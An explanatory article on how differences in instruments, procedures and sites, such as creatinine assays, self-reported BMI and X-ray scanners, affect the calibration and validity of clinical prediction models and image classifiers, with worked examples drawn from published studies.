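# How differences in measuring devices and data collection affect clinical machine learning

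## Whom and what a clinical data set represents

Clinical machine learning fits computer models to the records of past patients to estimate something about new ones, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture or how likely a patient is to die within three months. Each measurement in those records depends on the instrument, the staff who used it, and how they used it. These differ between hospitals, so a model that worked well where it was developed can do worse elsewhere, even if the patients are no different.

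### One patient, two hospitals

A patient with liver failure might give blood at two hospitals on the same morning. Both laboratories measure creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. The first uses the Jaffé method, in which creatinine reacts with picric acid to produce a red-orange colour, and an instrument measures how deep the colour is. The second uses an enzymatic assay, whose reaction is more specific to creatinine. Patients with liver failure often have jaundice, and bilirubin, the yellow pigment that causes it, interferes with the Jaffé reading. Kaya, Quast and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Creatinine assay interferences compromises MELD accuracy and may bias liver allocation* and found that Jaffé results were 6.2% higher than the enzymatic ones, plus a further 0.15 mg/dL. Blood that reads 2.0 mg/dL at the second hospital would therefore read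 about 2.27 at the first.

Each laboratory stores its number under the name "creatinine". From there it goes into the MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which many countries use to rank patients waiting for a liver. MELD is a short formula fitted to patient data, much simpler than a neural network, so the arithmetic is easy to follow. *Low sphingosine-1-phosphate plasma levels are predictive for increased mortality*, a study of patients with cirrhosis, gives it as:

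MELD = 10 × (0.957 × ln creatinine + 0.378 × ln bilirubin + 1.12 × ln INR + 0.643)

INR measures how slowly the blood clots. The score treats creatinine below 1.0 as 1.0 and creatinine above 4.0 as 4.0. For a patient with a bilirubin of 10 mg/dL and an INR of 1.9, the score rounds to 30 at the first hospital and 29 at the second.

One point may sound harmless, but the gap can be bigger. Kaiser, Kinny-Köster and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Different Creatinine Measurement Methods on Liver Transplant Allocation*, ran both methods on 1,013 blood samples from 445 transplant candidates in Leipzig. The score came out the same for 82% of the samples. Jaffé gave the higher score in 16% and the enzymatic assay in 1.5%. Above 20 points, the range in which most transplants take place, Jaffé gave the higher score in a third of the samples. In the worst case the same blood scored 31 by one method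 and 35 by the other. Bilirubin and INR were identical in both calculations, so a gap of that size means that the Jaffé reading was roughly half as high again. Yet the two sets of creatinine readings had a correlation of 0.989, which many people would take as proof that the methods are interchangeable. (Kaiser and colleagues tested only one manufacturer's kits, so the exact percentages may not carry over to others.)

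The enzymatic result is closer to the true creatinine concentration, but the first hospital's result may still suit the formula better, because a formula needs values measured the same way as those its developers fitted it to. Kaya and colleagues point out that the original MELD studies did not specify how their laboratories measured creatinine. They also corrected 251,637 scores in the US transplant registry for the Jaffé error, and 12.1% changed, none by more than two points.

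Statisticians use the term "measurement heterogeneity" when different sites, or the same site at different times, measure the same named quantity in different ways. A "site" here is a hospital, clinic or screening unit, with its own instruments, staff and habits at a given time.

### Patients, instruments, procedures and period

People who ask whether a data set is representative are usually asking about its patients' age, sex, ethnicity and severity of illness, which together make up the case mix. A data set also represents, or fails to represent, a range of instruments, such as scanner models and laboratory kits, and a range of procedures, such as how staff position a patient, when they take blood and how they phrase a question. It also represents a particular period, because instruments, procedures and patients all change over time.

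Procedures can matter even when no instrument is involved. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals examined 2,407 women with ovarian tumours and recorded whether each used hormonal therapy. About 20% of the variation in the answers came from which clinician was asking, and the recorded rate of use ranged from 0 to about 20%. A follow-up survey found that clinicians with high rates had asked more thoroughly, and that the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

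A data set can closely match a population's demographics and still leave out many of the devices used to scan that population. Suppose a region uses four makes of CT scanner, with half of all scans coming from make A, 30% from B, 18% from C and 2% from D. A university hospital assembles 2,000 scans from patients who match the region's population almost exactly in age, sex and ethnicity. But the hospital bought all its scanners from make A, so the data set has no scans from the makes that produce the other half of the region's scans.

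### Two meanings of "representative"

The obvious fix is to collect scans from all four makes, but then we have to decide how many to collect from each. In four papers published in 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller found six different uses of the phrase "representative sample", one of which was merely an unsupported assertion. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) extended this survey to machine learning in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* and concluded that the contrast between two of these uses matters most there. A representative sample can be a miniature of the population, with every group in its true proportion, or it can provide coverage, which only requires that every relevant group be present.

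In the invented region, a data set of 2,000 scans that matched the region's mix of scanners would contain 40 from make D. If one patient in twenty has the disease, only about two of those 40 scans would come from patients with the disease, too few to train or test a model on. A data set designed to cover every make might instead take 500 scans from each, including about 25 from patients with the disease.

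Borza, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Computational strategic recruitment for representation and coverage*, measured both aims on one scale, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a group of participants and a target distribution. It multiplies each category's share in the group by the logarithm of the ratio of that share to the target share, then adds up the results. Zero means a perfect match. For a population that is 40% young and 60% old, a 40/60 sample scores 0 as a miniature and 0.02 on coverage, where the target is equal shares. A 50/50 sample scores 0.02 as a miniature and 0 on coverage, and a 45/55 sample scores 0.005 on both. The two aims also conflict in practice. In All of Us, a large US research programme, heavy recruitment of Black and Hispanic participants up to 2020 improved coverage but moved the group further from census proportions. Borza and colleagues looked only at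 age, gender, race and ethnicity, but the formula could also be applied to scanner makes.

Which meaning to prefer depends on how the data set will be used. Training requires coverage, because a model cannot learn from cases missing from its data, while estimating how many alarms the whole region will get requires true proportions. If a developer can collect only one data set, coverage is usually the safer choice, because statisticians can weight an oversampled group down to its real share, but weighting cannot add diseased patients on make D.

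The number of patients needed to cover every combination of patient and scanner characteristics grows quickly. Three age bands, two sexes, four ethnic groups, four scanner makes and three scanning protocols give 288 combinations. A data set of 2,000 patients, spread evenly, would have about seven patients per combination and about one diseased patient for every three combinations. Developers therefore have to decide which differences are likely to matter, and that requires some knowledge of the instruments.

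### How a shifted score escapes the usual measure

Finding out whether a gap in the data does harm requires measuring the model's performance, and the most popular measure can miss the harm entirely. The table shows invented results for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom turn out to have the disease. Hospital B has the same patients as hospital A, but its instrument reads high, which adds ten percentage points to every predicted risk.

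| Group | Patients | With the disease | Predicted risk, hospital A | Predicted risk, hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 10 | 2% | 12% |
| 2 | 300 | 30 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 30% |
| 4 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 50% |

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. A model is perfectly calibrated at hospital A, where 30 of the 300 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the disease. At hospital B, its average prediction is 20%, but the true rate is still 10%.

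The threshold is the score at or above which the software flags a patient. Suppose both hospitals set it at 15%. Hospital A then flags groups 3 and 4, which is 200 people. Sensitivity, the share of diseased patients that the software flags, is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Specificity, the share of healthy patients that it does not flag, is 760 out of 900, or 84%. At hospital B, group 2 also reaches the threshold, so the software flags 500 people, half of the total. Sensitivity rises to 90%, but specificity falls to 54% and false alarms rise from 140 to 410. An instrument that read low could instead push group 3 under the threshold, which would reduce sensitivity to 40%.

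The AUC, or c-statistic, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC is 0.80 at both hospital A and hospital B. It depends only on the order of the scores, and adding ten points to every patient's score does not change that order.

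This works only when every patient's value shifts by the same amount. Pooling the two hospitals' records lowers the AUC to 0.76, because some healthy patients at B score above diseased patients at A. Real instruments also rarely err by a constant amount. The Jaffé error grows with the creatinine level and depends on bilirubin, so it can change the order of patients even within a single hospital.

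### Why no model is validated once and for all

Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same population that supplied the training data, for example by setting aside a random fifth of the records. External validation tests it on new patients from another place or a later time. In the invented region, a random fifth of the university hospital's scans would all come from make A, so an internal test could not reveal a problem with makes B, C or D, however many scans it used.

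External validation can reveal it, but Van Calster and colleagues argue that even a good external result never justifies calling a model "validated", because patients and measurements vary, and both change over time.

In a study of ovarian cancer models at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of the women at specialist oncology centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% elsewhere. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at the specialist centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 at the others. The performance of a model that predicts deaths from COVID-19 varied far more across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. In a new place, its expected AUC ranges from 0.63 to 0.87, and its expected ratio of actual to predicted deaths from 0.23 to 1.89. The same model might therefore predict about four times the actual number of deaths in one hospital and about half in another.

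A model's AUC can fall at a new site even if the model still works, because patients who are more alike are harder for any model to rank. Across 104 models for cardiovascular disease, the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in outside data, and Van Calster and colleagues attributed about a third of the fall to more uniform patients.

Measurements vary with the equipment manufacturer, the method and timing, the clinician's judgement, the body's rhythms and local habits in ordering tests. The methods used to measure outcomes vary too. Across 27 studies of models that predict delirium, researchers diagnosed it with at least ten methods, from structured interviews to a later reading of the chart, and the reported incidence varied widely as a result. Better measurement can also make predictions worse, if a new hospital measures more strictly than the hospital that supplied the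 training data. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) works out this effect mathematically.

The clearest example of change over time is EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers tracked its performance over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model predicted 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the model predicted 7.6%, so its predictions had gone from about 1.4 times the true rate to 2.7 times. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout. These real data show the same pattern as the table above, although the cause was probably not an instrument, since patients grew older and surgery and anaesthesia improved. Using a model can also make its predictions too high, because fewer high-risk patients die if its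 warnings lead doctors to treat them in time.

Van Calster and colleagues therefore reject rules that declare a model validated once its AUC passes 0.7 or 0.8. At Hospital B, the model would comfortably pass the 0.7 threshold while flagging half the patients. They accept, though, that good results on recent data from tens of varied locations would be reassuring, and they recommend that every hospital test a model locally before using it.

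A claim that data came from tens of varied locations also needs checking. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* (Wynants, Kent and colleagues, 2019) examined 50 cardiovascular prediction studies labelled "multicenter". They included between 2 and 5,473 centres, and 23 of the studies did not describe what kind of centres these were.

### Where the data come from

*Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz, 2020) is the best-known count of where training patients come from, though it is now several years old. It covers studies from 2015 to 2019 that trained diagnostic algorithms on US patients. Of the 74 studies found, 56 used at least one group of patients whose location could be identified. California appeared in 22 of the 56, Massachusetts in 15 and New York in 14. About 60% relied on these three states alone, according to Stanford HAI, the university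 institute that published the brief. Thirty-four states did not appear at all. The count does not cover scanners, and a state is at best a rough guide to the equipment in its hospitals.

A newer review, *State of abdominal CT datasets* (Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues, 2026), does cover devices. It examined 45 public collections of abdominal CT scans, with about three quarters of the data coming from North America and Europe. It also rated the variety of scanners and scanning protocols in the 22 collections with at least 100 cases. Eleven got the worst rating, which meant a single scanner model or only high-end research equipment. Eight got the best, one fell in between, and two had too little information to judge. The ratings are based on published documentation and are only as reliable as that documentation. Still, they show that the number of hospitals is a poor predictor of the variety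 of machines. Two of the eight best-rated collections came from a single hospital each, while a German collection from two centres got the worst rating.

The same review found that only 23,746 of the 47,049 scans in the 45 collections were original, and the rest were copies from earlier collections. One well-known set of liver scans consists entirely of cases from an older set, so a developer who trained a model on the older set and used the newer one for external validation would be testing on the training data.

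Commercial products show a similar pattern. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, gathered the published evidence on 173 radiology products certified for sale in Europe. Of the studies in an earlier review, which ran to May 2020, 25% used data from several scanner manufacturers, compared with 34% of those added by March 2023. The share with data from several centres rose from 30% to 41%. Still, about two thirds of the newer studies did not report data from more than one manufacturer. In digital pathology, according to *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* (2024), about two thirds of the studies that gave scanner details used a single scanner platform. Counting by study somewhat understates how widely products have been tested, since several single-scanner studies of one product can cover different scanners. The same article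 notes that most radiology products with published evidence had been tested on multiple scanners once all their studies were taken together.

Outsiders cannot do this calculation for most products. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared up to 2023. Their public summaries gave study site locations for 18.4% of the devices and patient demographics for 4.5%.

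## A diabetes risk model whose predictors are measured differently in practice

Research staff collecting data for a risk model usually weigh participants and measure their height. A doctor who later uses the model in a busy clinic may just ask patients for both numbers. In *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022) examined how this difference would affect a model that predicts who will develop type 2 diabetes within six years.

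The model has four predictors: age, fasting blood glucose, triglycerides (a type of blood fat) and body mass index, or BMI, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Its developers fitted it to 11,564 adults in rural China, 659 of whom developed diabetes. Luijken and colleagues tested it on 15,464 people who had check-ups at a Japanese hospital, 192 of whom developed diabetes within six years. At first, the actual number of cases was only 0.47 times the predicted number, because diabetes was less than a third as common in the Japanese group. The researchers did not attribute the error to measurement, since they assumed that staff had weighed and measured people in both groups. After they adjusted the model's baseline risk, the ratio of actual to predicted cases was 1.02 and the AUC was 0.87.

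Then they changed only the BMI values. They had no self-reported weights for these people, so they altered each measured BMI to simulate how self-reporting might change it. The model's ranking of patients and its overall accuracy hardly changed, but in the worst case its average predicted risk was wrong by a factor of about 1.5.

### Shift, scale and noise

Statisticians describe a difference between two measuring methods with the equation

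W = a + bX + e

Here X is the value the developers' method would give, and W is the value the clinic's method gives. The constant a is a shift, such as a new glucose meter that always reads a little high. The number b is a change of scale. If heavier people understate their weight by more than lighter people do, b is below 1. The last term, e, is random noise, which averages zero but differs from one measurement to the next. Noise can come from human judgement as well as instruments. The Wells score for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) includes a judgement of whether another diagnosis is less likely. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' agreement on that item was only 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

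A shift is the easiest of the three to follow. Suppose a model calculates the log-odds of disease, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a risk p, as

log-odds = −2 + W

A patient whose reading is 0 has log-odds of −2, which is a risk of 11.9%. If the clinic's instrument reads 0.5 too high, the log-odds become −1.5 and the predicted risk becomes 18.2%. This shift multiplies every patient's odds by 1.65. It leaves the AUC unchanged, as the high readings at hospital B did in the earlier example.

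A change of scale spreads the predictions out or pulls them closer together. With b = 2, a patient whose true value is 1 gets a predicted risk of 50% instead of 27%, and a patient whose true value is −1 gets 1.8% instead of 4.7%. The calibration slope measures this effect. Statisticians estimate it by fitting a line that relates actual outcomes to predictions, using log-odds for a logistic model like this one. A slope of 1 is ideal, a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the average. Here the slope is 0.5. The model still ranks patients in the same order, but only because it has a single predictor. In a model with several, doubling one would give it too much weight relative to the others.

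The effect of noise is easiest to calculate in a linear model, which predicts a quantity instead of a risk. Suppose the true value X is normally distributed across patients with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and is also the outcome that the model should predict. The developers' measurements contain noise with a variance of 0.25. The reliability of their readings, meaning the share of the variance that reflects real differences between patients, is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. A fitted model will therefore multiply each reading by 0.8. This is correct because patients with a reading of 2 have a true value of 1.6 on average, and noise accounts for the other 0.4.

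The noise at the clinic has a variance of 1.0, so the reliability is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Patients with a reading of 2 there have an average true value of only 1.0, but the model still predicts 1.6. The calibration slope is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

This calculation is exact for a linear model but only approximate for a logistic one, because averaging an S-shaped risk curve over random noise slightly changes its shape. The approximation is still decent. In their 2019 paper, Luijken and colleagues simulated logistic models with noise variances of 0.25, 1 and 4. For the three combinations in which the clinic's readings were noisier than the developers', the linear formula gives an average slope of 0.425, compared with 0.38 in the simulations. The models' AUC also fell, from 0.745 to 0.655, because noise changes how patients are ranked, which a uniform shift in readings can't do.

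The 2022 study extended these simulations to models that predict when something will happen, using a million simulated patients at a time. Luijken and colleagues measured overall error with the index of prediction accuracy, which compares the model's Brier score with the score from giving everyone the average risk. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for an event, 0 for none). A perfect model has an index of 1, a model no better than using the average risk has an index of 0, and a negative index means doctors would do better to ignore the model and use the average risk. With matching measurements, the AUC was 0.74 and the index was 0.17. Across all the mismatches they tried, the AUC fell as low as 0.58, mostly because of noise, and the index fell as low as −0.17.

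### When better measurements make predictions worse

If the two sites are swapped, the developers' measurements have a reliability of 0.5 and the clinic's have a reliability of 0.8. The model multiplies every reading by 0.5, so it predicts 1.0 for patients who read 2, although their true average is 1.6. The calibration slope is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The model's predictions are too close to the average because the developers fitted it to noisier readings than the clinic's.

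This can leave patients who need treatment without it. Suppose doctors treat anyone with a predicted value of at least 1. Out of 1,000 patients, 159 have a true value above 1. With the noisy readings, the model flags 79 patients, 52 of them correctly. With the cleaner readings, it flags 37, 36 of them correctly. False alarms fall from 27 to 1, but the model misses 123 patients who need treatment, up from 107. If it were refitted to the cleaner readings, it would flag 132 patients, 102 of them correctly.

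The cleaner readings improve the model's ranking and reduce its average squared error from 0.50 to 0.31 (refitting would reduce it to 0.20), but they worsen its calibration, and therefore any decision that depends on a fixed threshold. The 2019 logistic simulations showed the same pattern. When the clinic's readings were cleaner than the developers', the AUC rose from 0.655 to 0.745 and the Brier score improved slightly, but the calibration slope averaged 3.1. Someone who checked only the AUC and the Brier score would conclude that the model worked well in the new setting. Luijken and colleagues warn that this could easily happen when researchers validate a model on clinical trial data, because trial staff tend to measure more carefully than staff in routine care.

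### The same patients, measured two ways

Simulations can only show what would follow from an assumed difference. In *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models*, Luijken, Wynants and colleagues (2020) used data from real patients for whom two versions of a predictor were available. They fitted each model with one version and tested it with the other. Because the patients were the same, case mix could not explain any change in performance.

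They tried nine such swaps, several of which involved no new instrument. One model for ovarian cancer uses the diameter of the largest solid part of a tumour, capped at 50 mm. If its users forgot the cap, the calibration slope would fall to 0.71 and the predicted odds of cancer would be about 1.55 times too high overall, while the AUC would drop by less than 0.01. Another model estimates whether a patient with bowel cancer carries an inherited mutation, partly from how many relatives have had the disease. When the researchers left out relatives more distant than parents, siblings and children, the actual odds were about 1.5 times the predicted odds, and the AUC again barely changed.

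Most of the alternative versions were good predictors. The ovarian cancer model had an AUC of 0.94 whether the researchers used the capped or the uncapped diameter for both fitting and testing. Problems arose when they fitted a model with one version and tested it with the other.

The largest effects came from a model that uses the hormone hCG to predict whether an early pregnancy will continue. Staff can measure hCG in blood or urine, but urine values were weaker predictors, with an AUC of 0.81 against 0.90. When a model fitted to urine values was given blood values, it ranked the women better, with an AUC about 0.08 higher. Yet its calibration slope was 1.67, the actual odds were about four times the predicted odds, and its overall accuracy got worse. Less noise alone would not produce this result, but the urine readings were also higher on average than the blood readings, so the swap shifted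 the values substantially as well as making them less noisy. The data set had only 75 women, and the estimates are uncertain enough that overall accuracy may not have worsened. Switching between two laboratory kits for blood hCG made little difference, though that result is also uncertain because of the small sample.

### Checking for trouble without data from the clinic

The simulation with the diabetes model is an example of what Luijken and colleagues call quantitative prediction error analysis. It requires a set of patients with known outcomes, but no data from the clinic that will use the model. It has seven steps:

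1. State what the model should predict, for whom, and how the clinic will measure each predictor. In the example, the target was the six-year risk of diabetes in Asian adults attending check-ups, with BMI calculated from the height and weight they report.
2. Compare those methods with the ones behind the available data.
3. Pick the predictor whose measurement is likely to differ most. They picked BMI.
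4. Write an equation that links the two versions. They used W = a + bX + e, with X as measured BMI and W as self-reported BMI.
5. Search the literature for plausible values. They let a range from −1 to 0, b from 0.9 to 1, and the standard deviation of e from 0 to 1.5.
6. Use the equation to generate a new BMI for each person, recalculate everyone's risk, and compare the results with what actually happened to them.
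7. Report the range of results along with the assumptions.

If the results look bad, the developers can ask clinics to weigh and measure patients, or they can refit the model to self-reported values. Luijken and colleagues thought a new study to refit this model would probably not be worthwhile. The average predicted risk was only about 1%, so even predictions that were off by a factor of 1.5 would rarely change a decision.

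They describe that error as an overestimate, which seems inconsistent with their own assumptions. Every shift and scale change they allowed lowers BMI or leaves it unchanged. With the largest changes, a measured BMI of 25 becomes −1 + 0.9 × 25 = 21.5. A lower BMI should produce a lower predicted risk, and in the paper's general simulations, shifting the predictor moved the predictions in the same direction. Rosella, Corey and colleagues (2012) found the same pattern in *The influence of measurement error on calibration, discrimination, and overall estimation*, which simulated reporting errors in a diabetes model that uses only BMI. If men understated their weight by 3 kg, their average predicted risk fell by 1.4 percentage points, in a group where 9.2% developed diabetes within ten years. The AUC changed by at most 0.01.

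Noise does have the opposite effect and raises the average predicted risk. In the model above with log-odds of −2 + W, a reading that is 1 too high gives a risk of 26.9% and one that is 1 too low gives 4.7%. Their average is 15.8%, compared with the correct 11.9%. Rosella and colleagues had expected random errors to cancel out and were surprised to find that they raised the average risk. But the effect is too small to explain a factor of 1.5 here. For noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 BMI points to raise the average risk by half, each extra point would have to increase the rate of diabetes by roughly 80%. In Rosella and colleagues' equation for men, going from a BMI of 26 to 27 raises the odds by about 21%. It is therefore best to treat the factor of 1.5 as the size of the possible error, and people who understate their weight can expect predictions that are too low. This matters little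 for someone at average risk, but a person with a true risk of 15% might be told 10%.

The analysis depends on the values chosen in step five. The sources for the BMI ranges included studies of high-school students, overweight Dutch workers and Mexican women, while the model was meant for Asian adults at check-ups. Reporting habits vary between groups. According to *Accuracy and usefulness of BMI measures based on self-reported weight and height*, older people overstate their height more often, and young women are especially likely to understate their weight. The chosen extremes may also overstate the error. Rosella and colleagues cite a review in which people understated their weight by 1.7 kg and overstated their height by 2.5 cm on average. For the average man in their Canadian survey, those errors would lower BMI by about 1.25 points. The most extreme values in the diabetes example would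 lower it by about 3.6 points, nearly three times as much.

Measurement methods may differ within a single data set. The European cohort EPIC, which researchers have used to build diabetes models, recruited about 520,000 people through 23 centres. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) note in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* that EPIC's methods for measuring body size varied.

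The seven-step version also changes only one predictor, though others may differ too. For instance, some patients eat before a "fasting" glucose test. The analysis can add random noise to a measurement but cannot remove noise that is already there, so it cannot directly test the case in which the clinic measures better than the researchers did. Software can also hide a problem. Many functions in the statistical program R subtract the group's average before calculating risks, which shrinks the effect of a shift, but a doctor calculating one patient's risk usually gets no such correction.

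Correcting the model for measurement error, so that it describes the relation between the outcome and the true value, can worsen its calibration in practice. In the linear example with the noisier clinic, a corrected model would multiply each reading by 1 instead of 0.8, and its calibration slope at the clinic would be 0.5 instead of 0.625. Few other methods are available. Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, found 18 papers on how to build models that keep working in new populations. Only one dealt with measurement error, and its advice was to measure predictors the same way where the model is developed and where it is used.

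If there are no good published values for a, b and e, Luijken and colleagues suggest estimating them directly. Staff at the clinic could ask a sample of patients for their height and weight and then measure both. This is probably much less work than validating the model there, which would require waiting six years to see who develops diabetes.

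## X-ray classifiers that recognise the scanner or the hospital

The developers of the diabetes model chose its four predictors, whereas the developers of a neural network that reads X-rays supply only images and the correct diagnoses. Training then finds whatever patterns in the pixels help to predict the diagnosis, including some that come from the scanner. If one scanner took most of the X-rays of sick patients, the network can score new images partly by which scanner took them. Researchers call a pattern a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data without reflecting the disease.

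Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, collected 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, 3% of which showed a fracture. They ran each X-ray through a network trained to recognise objects in everyday photographs, condensed its output to ten numbers, and fitted a logistic regression to predict fracture from them. The regression had an AUC of 0.78 on 5,970 test X-rays from other patients.

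The same image features also predicted 19 other variables better than chance. Five described the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall), and the other 14 described how the hospital had handled the X-ray, such as the department, the scanner and the waiting time. The features distinguished the two most common scanner models with an AUC of 1.00 and the two most common brands with an AUC of 0.98. They also predicted whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority, with an AUC of 0.79, about the same as for the fracture itself.

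The researchers also predicted fractures without the image, using only the process variables that staff knew when they took the X-ray. This gave an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

### How a scanner comes to predict a fracture

A scanner doesn't break hips, but the same events can lead to both a fracture and a particular scanner. Suppose an 80-year-old falls at home and can't stand up. An ambulance takes her to the emergency department, where a doctor suspects a fracture, marks the X-ray order as a priority and sends her to the department's own machine. A 55-year-old whose hip has ached for a year gets an appointment at an outpatient clinic, which has a different machine. The first patient is much more likely to have a fracture, and her X-ray carries the traces of the emergency department's scanner. (The timing of a laboratory order can reflect a doctor's suspicion in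 the same way.)

Badgeley and colleagues found some evidence that symptoms determined which scanner each patient went to. When they selected patients with and without fractures who had similar symptoms, the odds of a fracture became equal on the two busiest scanners.

A model that uses this shortcut partly repeats what the doctor already suspected. That may not matter if the software works alone, but a radiologist who knows that the patient is old and has fallen, and then sees a high score, may count the same evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient's traits as if the two were independent, which gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that allowed for the overlap. The loss is small. However, the shortcut also depends on how the hospital is organised, so if the emergency department and the clinic exchanged machines, a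 model that relied only on the scanner would give high scores to the wrong patients.

### Breaking the link with a matched test set

To find out how much of the 0.78 came from shortcuts, Badgeley and colleagues built test sets in which the shortcuts could not help:

1. They took all 207 fracture X-rays in the test set.
2. For each one, they looked for the fracture-free X-ray that was most similar in the chosen variables, such as age, symptoms and scanner, and used no X-ray twice.
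3. They discarded all the other fracture-free X-rays.
4. They ran the same model, without retraining it, on what remained.

An invented example shows how matching on scanner reveals a model that relies on the scanner. Suppose a test set has 1,000 X-rays, 50 of them with fractures. The emergency scanner took 330 of the X-rays, including 45 with fractures, and the clinic scanner took the other 670, including 5 with fractures. A model that scores X-rays only by scanner, with emergency X-rays scored higher, has an AUC of 0.80, because 90% of the fracture X-rays came from the emergency scanner but only 30% of the others did. Matching on scanner leaves 45 X-rays with fractures and 45 without from the emergency scanner, plus 5 of each from the clinic scanner. Now 90% of both groups come from the emergency scanner, so the model's AUC falls to 0.50. A model that detects fractures would still do well.

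The table shows what happened to the real model.

| Variables matched | X-rays | Scanners | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, full test set | 5,970 | 11 | 0.78 |
| None, random fracture-free X-rays | 416 | 10 | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 405 | 9 | 0.76 |
| All five patient traits | 416 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Patient traits and hospital process | 411 | 6 | 0.52 |

The second row is a control, which shows that using a smaller test set in which half the X-rays have fractures does not by itself reduce the AUC. Matching on age and sex also hardly changed the AUC, so a developer who balanced only the demographics would have found nothing wrong. After matching on everything, the model was no better than guessing.

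Matching removed 93% of the test X-rays, which made the estimate of the final AUC less precise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.58, so the model may have had a slight ability to detect fractures. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the 411 X-rays came from only 186 patients and images of the same patient tend to resemble each other.

Matching also changes the mix of cases. In the full test set, 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture, the average age was 61 and 19% of the X-rays were of people who had recently fallen. In the fully matched set, the figures were 50%, 74 and 40%. A hospital therefore can't use the result to estimate how many fractures the model would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. Matching removes some real medical information too, since older people break their hips more often. Researchers can match only on recorded variables, so a model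 that does well on a matched test set may still be using a shortcut based on something nobody recorded.

### A hip fracture model that passed the test

Badgeley and colleagues also used matching to test a model that Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide, Australia. The model's AUC was 0.99 on both a random selection of cases and a matched one.

The two models differed in many ways. The Adelaide team had twice as many training X-rays as the New York team, 12% of them with fractures, and people had checked some of the labels. In New York, only 572 training X-rays showed a fracture, and software had inferred the labels from doctors' notes. The Adelaide team also trained a separate network to find the hip joint and crop the image around it, which removed the edges where markers and other traces of the scanner often appear. Their classifier then processed the cropped image at 1,024 × 1,024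 pixels, whereas the New York model processed the whole X-ray at 299 × 299, a size at which a thin fracture line can easily disappear.

Badgeley and colleagues deliberately kept their model simple because they wanted to compare many models rather than build the best one. Their result therefore shows that a model can reach a respectable AUC of 0.78 while using little or no evidence of the fracture itself, but not that hip fracture software generally depends on shortcuts. The Adelaide model also had an easier test, since fewer variables were available for matching. All its patients came through the emergency department, which probably gave it less opportunity to use shortcuts.

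### Pneumonia at two hospitals

Several of the same researchers had encountered the problem earlier in chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or from both. They reserved X-rays from Indiana for external validation.

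The network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays pooled from the same two hospitals. Yet its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. The pooled figure could exceed both because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so recognising the hospital was enough to separate many of the patients with pneumonia from those without it. When Zech and colleagues ranked patients by hospital alone, without using the images, the AUC was 0.861. The network's AUC on X-rays from Indiana was 0.815.

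Part of the gap in pneumonia rates came from how each site produced its labels. Mount Sinai's labelling software counted a case whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the other two sites were less likely to count such mentions. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays also came from inpatients who were too ill to go to the radiology department.

A network trained to recognise the hospital where an X-ray was taken correctly identified 99.95% of those from NIH and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. It relied heavily on the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but covering the tokens would not have stopped it from recognising the hospital. The network divides each image into 49 regions, and in NIH X-rays an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

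A network also sorted 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai into inpatient and emergency cases without a mistake. The researchers later found that the wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones, and that the archive stored the Fujifilm images with light and dark reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model developed for a single hospital could still use differences between scanners as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

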